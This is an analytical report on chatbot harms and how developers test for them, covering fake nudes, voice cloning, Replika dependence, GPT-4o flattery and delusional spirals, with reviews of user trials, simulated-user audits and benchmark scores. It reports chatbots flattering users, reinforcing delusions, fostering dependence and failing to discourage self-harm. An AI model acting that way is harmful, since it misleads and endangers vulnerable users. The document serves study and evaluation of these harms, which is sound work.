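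The editorial identified the product, the people at risk and even the form the delusion might take, but it was not based on any cases. Østergaard called it a "gut feeling" in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and *Chatbots and delusions*, a later editorial, calls the original concern "merely based on speculation". Østergaard (2025) subtitled his follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, presents him as a scientist whose prediction seems to have come true. That is fair, except that he wrote about people prone to psychosis, and Brooks had no psychiatric history.

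Even a developer who did not believe the editorial could have turned Østergaard's imaginary patient into a test. A tester could have sent a chatbot the message about carbon emissions and checked whether it urged the patient to get some sleep or helped with the email.

The developer OpenAI warned about emotional reliance in its *GPT-4o system card*, dated 8 August 2024. It reported that people in early tests had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company thought these cases "appear benign" but called for research into possible longer-term effects. It suggested that users might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships, and that a chatbot's memory could make people dependent on the chatbot.

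OpenAI described the harm in specific terms and said it intended to study emotional reliance further, but it did not set a date or a level of attachment that would delay a release.

### The seven cases compared

The table lists the earliest warnings and reports described so far, but earlier ones may exist. Where a developer did not clearly acknowledge a harm, the table lists the first action that implied acknowledgement.

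| Case | Release | Earliest specific warning | First public report of harm | Developer's acknowledgement | First routine test or binding rule | How testing missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes from open image models | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | DeepNude, June 2019 | August 2022 | November 2022 (sexual images removed from training data) | May 2025 (US law on publication); December 2026 (EU ban on the tools) | Foreseen, no published test |
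| Undressing with Grok | Photo editing on X, December 2025 | 404 Media, May 2025 | May 2025, before this release | January 2026 | US law already in force; December 2026 (EU ban) | Foreseen, apparently not tested |
| Fraud with cloned voices | ElevenLabs beta, January 2023 | Energy-firm fraud, 2019 | 2019; misuse linked to this product, January 2023 | January 2023 | Four of six products still had no consent check in 2025 | Foreseen, stricter checks left until after launch |
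| Dependence on Replika | 2017 | Only Weizenbaum's general remark, 1976 | Users' posts, from 2017 | March 2023 | January 2026 (California law, in part) | Apparently not tested; good ratings hid it |
| Harm to teenagers on Character.AI | Autumn 2022 | Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021 (not specific to teenagers) | October 2024 | December 2024 (separate model for teenagers) | January 2026 (California law) | Foreseen in part, apparently not tested |
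| Flattery by GPT-4o | April 2025 | Sharma and colleagues, October 2023 | April 2025 | April 2025 | By August 2025 (OpenAI's tests) | Foreseen, not tested; staff's unease overruled |
| Delusional spirals | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Østergaard, August 2023 | By July 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI's tests) | Foreseen after release, not tested |

OpenAI responded four or five days after release, X after five and ElevenLabs after seven. Developers took far longer when the harm happened in private conversations. Character Technologies took about two years, OpenAI took 33 months to respond to delusional spirals, and Luka took about six years.

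Some developers that responded quickly had still had warning before release. X launched its photo editor nearly eight months after 404 Media reported that people were using Grok to undress women. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 38 months after DeepNude, and ElevenLabs opened its beta more than three years after the energy firm's loss.

OpenAI's tests came much sooner after its public failures than after the research. GPT-5, the first model for which OpenAI published sycophancy measurements, came about 22 months after the sycophancy paper but less than four months after the failed update. OpenAI's tests for delusions came 26 months after Østergaard's editorial but two months after the company publicly acknowledged the problem. These intervals suggest that OpenAI could have built such tests earlier if it had made them a priority. The work on delusions took longer than two months, though,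 since more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI over several months and some of its research must have begun before the acknowledgement.

There was the same delay within OpenAI over emotional reliance. The company described it on 8 August 2024 and announced more than 14 months later, on 27 October 2025, that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. By then GPT-4o, the model that had prompted the concern, was no longer ChatGPT's default.

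Laws took longer still. The American law against publishing fake nudes came 33 months after Stable Diffusion was released, and the European ban on tools that make them came 52 months after. These figures depend on the starting date, since the European ban came only 11 months after X launched its photo editor.

### The dispute over foreseeability

"We can't predict every issue," OpenAI wrote after withdrawing the April 2025 update, adding that real-world use helps it to spot subtle problems. That is true, and users of the update noticed within days what the company's formal tests had missed. Developers also learn from use how common a problem is, which they cannot learn from a list of risks. A developer that waited until it had examined every published warning would never release anything, and people who benefit from chatbots would be worse off.

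Developers can't predict every issue, but they should still test for the ones people have already predicted. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it "didn't see as much even a year ago". The number of people doing so may well have grown, but OpenAI had published its concern about emotional reliance nine months earlier.

OpenAI's argument in court that Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT was "unforeseeable" is harder to defend. Under American negligence law, foreseeability generally depends on whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. By that standard, it was easy to foresee that a suicidal teenager would confide in a popular chatbot.

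The Raine family's allegation that OpenAI cut months of safety evaluation to one week matters more for some harms than for others. More time could have allowed longer test conversations about self-harm, which the family says were missing. For emotional reliance, more weeks of the usual tests would probably have achieved little, because OpenAI had no routine test for it. Its testers noticed signs of attachment anyway, so a better criticism is that the company judged these signs harmless for the time being and took more than a year to begin testing for emotional reliance routinely.

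### Allowing for hindsight

Correct warnings are easy to find once a harm has happened. A fair test of the critics' case would also count the warnings that came to nothing, but the list by Weidinger and colleagues is hard to score. Its entry on fraud comes true if even one criminal uses a model to write a better scam email. Another describes a model working out NASA's biggest security weakness from a large collection of documents, and whether that has happened depends on how minor a secret counts. Depending on how strictly they read the entries, readers could find almost no failures among the ten anticipated risks, or several. Even a high success rate would not be very impressive, because the predictions are so broad.

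A conscientious tester who followed the list would also have focused on other harms. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that the observed risks, such as offensive language and leaked personal data, needed solutions and benchmarks. For the anticipated risks, including fraud and over-reliance, they asked only for further analysis of how likely each was. A developer with time to build tests for three of the ten anticipated risks, chosen at random, would have had a 53% chance of including at least one of fraud and over-reliance, and a 7% chance of including both.

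Testers could have done better than chance by ranking harms higher if people had already suffered them with cruder technology. By 2021, DeepNude had been used to make fake nudes, the energy firm had lost money to an impersonator, and Replika's users had described their dependence in posts. This rule would have moved all three harms well up the list. It would also have put political disinformation near the top, because automated submissions had swamped an American public consultation in 2017, so the list would not have been limited to the right harms.

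Another reason was that some of the tests took little effort. To run them, xAI needed only a few photographs, Character Technologies only a new account, and OpenAI only the published sycophancy tests. A developer does not need to be confident that a harm will occur to justify a test that takes an afternoon. Grok is the clearest case against a developer because the earlier warning described the same misuse of the same product.

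The developers' defence that they could not have anticipated a harm is strongest for delusional spirals. In 2023 the only specific evidence was one psychiatrist's guess, and a realistic test would have needed conversations lasting days or weeks. The defence weakened considerably in March 2025, when OpenAI's executives received emails from deluded users. The company still released GPT-5 that August, before its test for such conversations was ready.

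## Studies that follow users for weeks or months

In August 2024, OpenAI warned that people might come to rely emotionally on GPT-4o and called for research into the longer-term effects. This research requires longitudinal studies, which measure the same people more than once. A single test can show that heavy users of a chatbot are lonely, but not whether they were just as lonely before they started using it.

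Longitudinal studies vary in how well they separate a chatbot's effect from other influences in a person's life. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each person a version of the chatbot, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. In a repeated survey, people use whatever they like and researchers question them every few months. This shows which change came first, but people who turn to chatbots more may also differ in ways that nobody measured. In a matched comparison, researchers find non-users who resembled the users beforehand and follow both groups, but they can match people only on characteristics they have data on.

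### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known trial, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The results cover 981 people and more than 300,000 messages.

Participants were randomly assigned both a mode and a type of conversation. The modes were text, a voice with a professional manner, and a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some participants could talk about anything, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

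The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life). In the later version of the paper, neither the assigned mode nor the assigned type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on all four, and the association was strongest for emotional dependence.

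The summary of the first version, from March 2025, instead reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The analysis behind those results adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which can bias the comparison when the assigned mode itself affects that time. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.16, so the adjustment would compare a typical voice user who talked for six minutes with an unusually keen text user who typed for six minutes. Since keen users did worse on average, this comparison could make voice look beneficial even if it had no effect. Claims that the trial shows talking aloud to ChatGPT relieves loneliness rely on the older summary.

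### Why heavy use does not show cause

The researchers assigned modes and topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk. A participant who lost his job in the second week, for example, may have become lonelier and also had more time for ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this cannot account for later events. Loneliness may also lead people to use the chatbot more, or heavy use may make people worse off, as the result is often taken to show. The trial's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

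OpenAI also analysed over 4 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users for a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The larger sample makes the pattern more certain but does not explain it. To find out whether long use causes harm, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users a daily limit.

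The finding that the assigned conditions had no significant effect is also limited by how little participants used the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about how an engaging voice affects someone who listens to it all evening.

### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that users were affected by how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with them. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in this behaviour. A "relationship-seeking" chatbot showed emotion, joked, talked about itself and showed interest in the user.

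The researchers did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers *v* that they added to the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, as it ran. They multiplied the vector by a number *λ* between −1 and 1. At *λ* = 1 the model was at its warmest, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was formal and distant. They used a vector rather than written instructions, which would have been simpler, because a participant can get a model to stop following written instructions. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner, models that had only written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved less than a quarter of a point.

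In the main trial, 1,996 British adults had at least one conversation with the chatbot. The plan was for each person to talk with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized the topic (personal matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares everyone who had a warm version (*λ* above 0) with everyone who had a cold one (*λ* below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

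| Measure | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The averages don't show how people's responses changed over time. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at parting grew, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern familiar from addiction research.

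The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking fell. That label is too strong for a change in two questionnaire scores, and about a quarter of people would have fitted the description if both scores had drifted at random. Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fitted the pattern. Among people who had personal conversations with a warm version, one more in every 11 fitted it than among those who discussed politics with a cold one.

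A month of conversations with a warm AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and contact with other people combined). The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. People who discussed personal matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health at the end of the month than people who discussed politics, a difference few of them would notice.

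Attachment was greatest at a moderate warmth setting, *λ* = 0.5, and lower for the warmest version. The researchers also scored 100 existing models. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a *λ* of about 0.28, more than halfway from zero to 0.5.

### People using chatbots in their own lives

In both trials, researchers paid people to chat. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, instead surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times over a year. At any one time, between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot socially, for instance for company or advice about their lives. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in the next, four months later. People who had increased their use also tended to feel more isolated later. *Turning to chatbots when lonely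 may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design in more detail.

Greater chatbot use predicted later loneliness only when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. It did not predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection. The broader measure may change too slowly to pick up a real effect, or the single-question result may be a fluke, which is more likely in an exploratory analysis like this one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that even small increases in use made a difference on "measures of loneliness", which is misleading because only one measure showed a difference.

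*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study led from Aalto University in Finland, compared what 1,984 Replika users posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were 5,657 people who posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and 6,770 people who did not post about AI assistants.

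To match the groups, the researchers used a person's earlier posts to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, and compared people with similar estimates. They then applied a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users' change) − (comparison group's change)

If the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 5% among Replika users and from 4% to 4.5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. The method assumes that without Replika both groups would have changed by the same amount.

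On one of the paper's measures, the Replika users expressed loneliness 106% more than the voice-assistant group and 63% more than the other group. The gaps were 0.19 and 0.14 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small, so the percentages make them look larger than they are. Most of the gap also seems to come from the comparison groups, whose expressions of loneliness fell while the Replika users' hardly changed. Replika users' language suggesting suicidal thoughts also rose relative to both groups, by 28% and 38%.

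People who join a forum about companionship may write more about loneliness because that is the subject there, even if they feel no lonelier. The researchers also found their users through posts written from January 2023 onwards, so for some the year "after" probably includes the February 2023 Replika update, which upset many people. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an account of the study from the Finnish research institute HIIT, calls it one of the first "causal" examinations of the subject, but the paper itself says it cannot establish true causality.

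The interviews in the same paper are better evidence of what dependence looks like. One of the 15 interviewees no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Losing interest in friends is much closer to emotional reliance than sadness at the end of a paid study is.

A Stanford study reported in August 2026 is often mentioned alongside these, but it surveyed its 1,131 Character.AI users only once. Of those users, 244 also donated their chats. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they had come for companionship. The data don't establish the effect suggested in the headline, because unhappy people with few friends may use Character.AI more. The study is more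 useful as a warning about questionnaires, because just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

### Where the results disagree

The two trials seem to disagree about whether personal conversations increase dependence. In the first version of the MIT paper, people assigned to have personal conversations became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics. Averaging the two results would be misleading because the comparison groups differed. The British result deserves more weight because the MIT result does not appear in the later version of the paper.

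Studies disagree more sharply about loneliness. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions relieved loneliness as much as contact with another person did. Folk and Dunn found a possible increase in loneliness, and Kirk and colleagues found no effect. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because a chatbot can comfort someone briefly without making them less lonely in the long run. In the British trial, the warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better health.

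The studies also made different comparisons. The British trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so its result shows only that a month of added warmth made little difference to health, not that using a chatbot is harmless.

### Could a developer run such a trial before release?

These studies cost little for a company the size of OpenAI, though a small start-up might struggle to pay for one. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, or £1 for five minutes. At that rate, the roughly 37,500 conversations in their main trial cost between £38,000 and £75,000, not counting surveys, bonuses and staff. The MIT trial paid 981 people $100 each, or about $98,000 in total.

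Time is a bigger obstacle, because a developer can replace a model before a long study of it ends. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 and began replacing it with the flattering one on 24 April. A four-week trial that started on the day of the first release would have ended just as the replacement began. A year-long survey like Folk and Dunn's takes too long to help decide whether to approve a particular version.

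A developer could avoid this problem by testing a trait instead of a version. If a trial shows how users' attachment rises with a model's warmth, the developer can measure the warmth of each new model in an afternoon and delay only those in the risky range. This assumes that the relationship found with one model holds for others, which nobody has yet shown, so the developer would have to repeat the trial from time to time. A major new feature, such as a voice or a memory of past conversations, would also need a full trial.

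Drop-out can bias the comparison. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the MIT trial (39%) finished it. If people who felt worse were more likely to leave, the results would make the chatbot look safer than it was. The study by Kirk and colleagues suggests that high drop-out is avoidable, since 91% of those who started reached the final session, and the rate did not differ between the groups.

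Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot. In the MIT trial, participants on average became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised less, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT contributed or whether something else, such as the holidays, was the cause. Kirk and colleagues came closer to having a comparison group by following another 1,506 people who had a single session, but they did not assign people to that study at random. Such a group is hard to create now because people told to avoid the trial's chatbot can use another. A third of the British participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

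The most serious weakness is that the volunteers do not much resemble the people who were harmed. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, while Allan Brooks spent more than 14 hours a day with ChatGPT. About half of the MIT participants had full-time jobs, and most had never used a companion chatbot. By OpenAI's estimate, a trial of 2,000 typical users would include only one or two people showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

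### Which of the harms a trial could have caught

Emotional dependence on Replika is the clearest case of a harm that following users over time could have detected. Attachment was common among Replika's users, grew over time and could be detected by asking them simple questions. Luka, Replika's developer, could have given some new customers, chosen at random, a less affectionate companion and compared the two groups' attachment and contact with friends. Kirk and colleagues detected a difference in attachment within a month using conversations of a few minutes, and Luka had years to run its own comparison.

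A trial might also have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. OpenAI later concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The British trial supports that explanation, because people's early ratings overstated how much they would enjoy a warm chatbot later. Steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic. But users complained about the April 2025 update almost immediately, so a week-long trial that asked people whether they trusted the praise might have been enough.

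Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults. A trial of Character.AI with teenagers should not have come first, because no ethics committee should let researchers assign 14-year-olds to a chatbot that might engage them in sexual role-play. Testers posing as teenagers could have found that problem without involving a child. Once the company had fixed it, a supervised trial with parents' consent could have measured whether the safer version still drew teenagers away from their friends.

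A trial of this size would probably have missed delusional spirals, since they are rare and tend to involve very long conversations. But it could still detect a milder change that affects more people. After a month, British participants who had a warm chatbot rated AI about 5 points higher out of 100 than those who had a cold one on questions about whether it is really conscious and has feelings. The group that had only one session showed no such effect. Most participants still did not think AI was conscious, and a 5-point shift is far from a delusion. But several of the people interviewed about spirals had come to believe that their chatbot was alive, so a developer that saw this change in a trial would have had a reason to test much longer conversations.

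No trial of users, however long, would have revealed the harm from nudification apps, Grok's image editing or cloned voices, because the victims would not have been participants.

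## Simulated conversations, usage monitoring and staged release

Besides trials with volunteers, developers can test a chatbot on simulated users, monitor how real people use it, or release it gradually. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to identify what each method measures and omits.

Sociotechnical evaluation means testing software together with the people and institutions around it. Laura Weidinger, who led the 2021 DeepMind list of risks, also led a later paper that divides this testing into three layers. The first is capability, or what the model can produce. The second is human interaction, or how people use the system and how it affects them. The third is the effect on wider systems such as schools, the economy or public debate. For fake nudes, a tester at the first layer would check whether a model can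 make one from a photograph of a real person. At the second, the tester would find out how easily ordinary people can get the model to do this. At the third, the tester would study what happens in a school where any pupil can make these images.

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every generative AI safety test they knew of up to October 2023. Most belonged to the first layer, and three-quarters examined only text. They found no tests for video and four for audio, although ElevenLabs had opened its voice-cloning beta more than eight months earlier.

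Testing has moved only partly in that direction since then. The MIT and British trials belong to the second layer, but most of the new tests are simulated conversations, which resemble second-layer tests but involve no real person. They measure how a model treats an imaginary user, almost always in text. Much of the third-layer evidence in the seven cases came from outsiders, such as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which surveyed nudification sites.

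### How a simulated conversation works

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a typical design in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. One language model plays a vulnerable user, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third judges the replies.

The researchers wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a false belief confirmed or getting help with something risky. They gave the model playing the user a profile and instructed it to stay in character while trying to draw out a harmful reply. The conversation ended when this model labelled the attempt a success, or after ten turns (one message and one reply each). The judge then scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk. Running each profile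 three times with each of nine chatbots produced 810 conversations.

To check the judge, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, though that is a modest standard because the clinicians agreed only loosely with each other. The clinicians considered 80% of the exchanges at least broadly plausible and only 1% clearly artificial.

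Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user was manic or psychotic. But Claude models had played the user and judged the replies, so Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. Because this is still below 3.02, they conclude that the choice of models for those roles did not explain Sonnet 4.5's good result. That is probably right, but GPT-5's 3.02 came from the Claude judge, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Testing all nine chatbots both ways would have been a firmer check.

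### The pretend user affects the score

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, an influential early test from the summer of 2025, has the model Kimi K2 play a trusting "seeker" for 20 turns, starting from one of 30 opening messages. GPT-5 grades every reply for behaviour such as flattery, pushback and reinforcing delusions. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports a similar experiment with different characters, in which Claude 4 Sonnet did quite well despite doing badly on Spiral-Bench. One simulated user is therefore not enough to show how a chatbot treats vulnerable people in general.

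*AI Psychosis* (2026), which built its simulated users from old Reddit posts, acknowledges the related risk that the two models may reinforce each other, so some of the spiral could come from the model playing the user. Simulated people also tend to be simpler than real ones. *SimAI* (2026), which simulated 42 vulnerable users, found failures like those that psychologists had drawn out by playing the user themselves. That is encouraging, but the psychologists were acting too, and nobody has yet established that the findings hold for real users.

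Test results also depend on how testers reach the chatbot. They usually send messages through the API because it is quick and cheap. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants entered messages written by Kimi K2 by hand. The comparison used 56 conversations from 14 openings. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did worse on the website, by a smaller margin. On the website, which is what most people use, GPT-4o's score was three times GPT-5's.

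API tests are still useful for wrapper apps, because those apps use the API. But the results may not last. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed.

### Public scores in 2026

*DelusionEval* uses excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm, instead of simulated users. The test gives a new model each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, then grades the model's reply. The table shows the share of replies that showed each behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved that way.

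| Source of the replies | Delusional replies | Replies facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chats | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

Every model did better than the original chats, partly because a chatbot's replies vary and the researchers had picked excerpts with bad ones. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet when it answered the same messages again, its score fell from 86.2% to 50.3% (lower is better). Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's new replies is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

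Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies less often (32.3% of the time) than the newer GPT-4o. A small Qwen model had one of the lowest rates of delusional replies but discouraged self-harm or violence only 5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4, so a single overall score would hide a serious weakness.

Most excerpts contained up to 20 messages. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the tested models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the excerpts included another 350 earlier messages. But the test cannot show whether a better reply would have ended the spiral, because the next excerpt always continues from the original chatbot's reply.

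MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports how ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved in 48,540 simulated conversations. The benchmark has 809 criteria for behaviour, each tested in six scenarios, three with a teenager and three with an adult. The models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 53.1% of the time. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of cases and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%.

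The 1.7% result resembles the companion apps' reluctance to let users leave, but it may partly reflect a strict criterion, since an ordinary follow-up question might count as encouragement to continue. MIT Media Lab is still reviewing several of its definitions. The simulated users also put heavy pressure on the models. A more useful result for developers is that the models were 20 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to give emotional support without encouraging dependence.

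### From 27% to 92%

OpenAI published the best-known scores of this kind in October 2025, from tests of its own models. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the updated model. In conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share rose from 77% to 91%.

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to assess more than 1,800 replies. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement if half the replies were bad, so the experts did much better than chance but still disagreed about roughly one reply in four. A score of 92% measures how often the replies followed OpenAI's written policy, as its automatic grader applied it, and many clinicians might have judged some of them differently.

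OpenAI published three widely differing measures of its new model's improvement on mental health. Unacceptable replies fell by about 90% on the hard test, and the company estimated that they fell by 65% in real use. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. The large fall on the test may be partly because OpenAI used the same detailed guidelines to train the model and to track its performance.

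These figures don't measure how often harm occurs, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. To estimate harm, the company would also need to know how often such cases occur and how often a bad reply leaves someone worse off. Suppose hard cases make up 1 in 10,000 conversations and 1 in 50 bad replies does lasting damage. A test score of 92%, or a failure rate of 8%, would then mean 16 people harmed per 100 million conversations. The same score would mean 1,600 people harmed if hard cases made up 1 in 1,000 conversations and 1 in 5 bad replies did lasting damage.

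The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, similarly objects that OpenAI's mental-health scores for a later model measure whether a reply broke policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user.

OpenAI's tests have since become more realistic. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes long conversations in which simulated users adapted to the model's replies. It reports the share of individual replies that complied with OpenAI's policies. This measure can make a dangerous conversation look safe, because a chatbot that gives 49 good replies and then one that encourages suicide scores 98%. The share of conversations containing at least one serious failure would be more informative.

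### Forecasts from real conversations

A developer can better estimate how often a model will fail in real use by replaying a representative sample of ordinary chats and having the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's researchers had already demonstrated this method, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it before a release. The card predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol would give an unacceptable mental-health reply in about 0.02% of cases, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

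The same document gives an example of why hard tests do not predict rates. On difficult sexual prompts, the new model failed 5.2% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 5.6%. In the replayed conversations, however, the forecast rate of prohibited sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. A developer who looked only at the hard test would have missed this increase. The increase might be due to chance, since OpenAI compared several categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, but the forecast rate is still the more relevant figure.

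When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the estimates were close to the actual rates, typically differing by a factor of 1.2. This was not quite a test of forecasting, because the company already had real conversations with the model. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecast it had made before GPT-5.5's release, because it had since changed the method.

OpenAI also sampled only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and excluded conversations with images or audio. People who discuss their most private troubles may be more likely to refuse permission, and so be left out. Replaying text would reveal nothing about fake nudes or cloned voices.

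### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, the company can have software search the conversations and give staff only the totals. This protects privacy better than having staff read them, although users may still dislike having a machine judge their state of mind. Anthropic used this approach to measure sycophancy in requests for personal guidance, and OpenAI used it to estimate how many users showed signs of distress each week.

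A company can check an A/B test for harm as well as popularity. OpenAI did this when it tried GPT-5.5 Instant on real users. It looked for bad replies about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and saw no increase. It did not publish the number of users, so outsiders cannot tell how large an increase the test could have missed. OpenAI also said it would investigate differences between these results and those of its earlier tests.

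Some dangers are visible only over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier remarks that may matter in a later chat. If a user talks about suicide on Monday and asks an apparently harmless question on Thursday, ChatGPT can consider the two together.

In OpenAI's tests, the notes and related training improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and these could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later chats. OpenAI creates the notes only in serious cases and keeps them for a limited time.

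The work covers self-harm and violence, so it would probably have done little for Allan Brooks during most of his three weeks with ChatGPT, when he was talking about mathematics. A summary that recorded how often ChatGPT had assured him he was right might have helped, but OpenAI would then have to keep notes on many more people who are in no obvious danger.

Detecting a problem is also not the same as acting on it. OpenAI's software had reportedly flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages.

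### Releasing a model gradually

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and extends access if nothing goes wrong. The first group may be selected partners, as with OpenAI's Voice Engine, or a random share of users, as in an A/B test. If something does go wrong, the developer can withdraw the model before most people have it.

A gradual release can also include enough people to reveal rare harms. A release to 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users would include about 5,600 people showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, by OpenAI's estimate. Since most of these users would not know they were in a test, the developer has a duty to look for harm and to decide beforehand what would make it stop the release.

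The time between stages also matters. OpenAI extended the flattering update to everyone within two days, so the first users had little time to tire of the praise. Dependence takes longer to develop, and few companies would hold back a popular product for six months to check for it.

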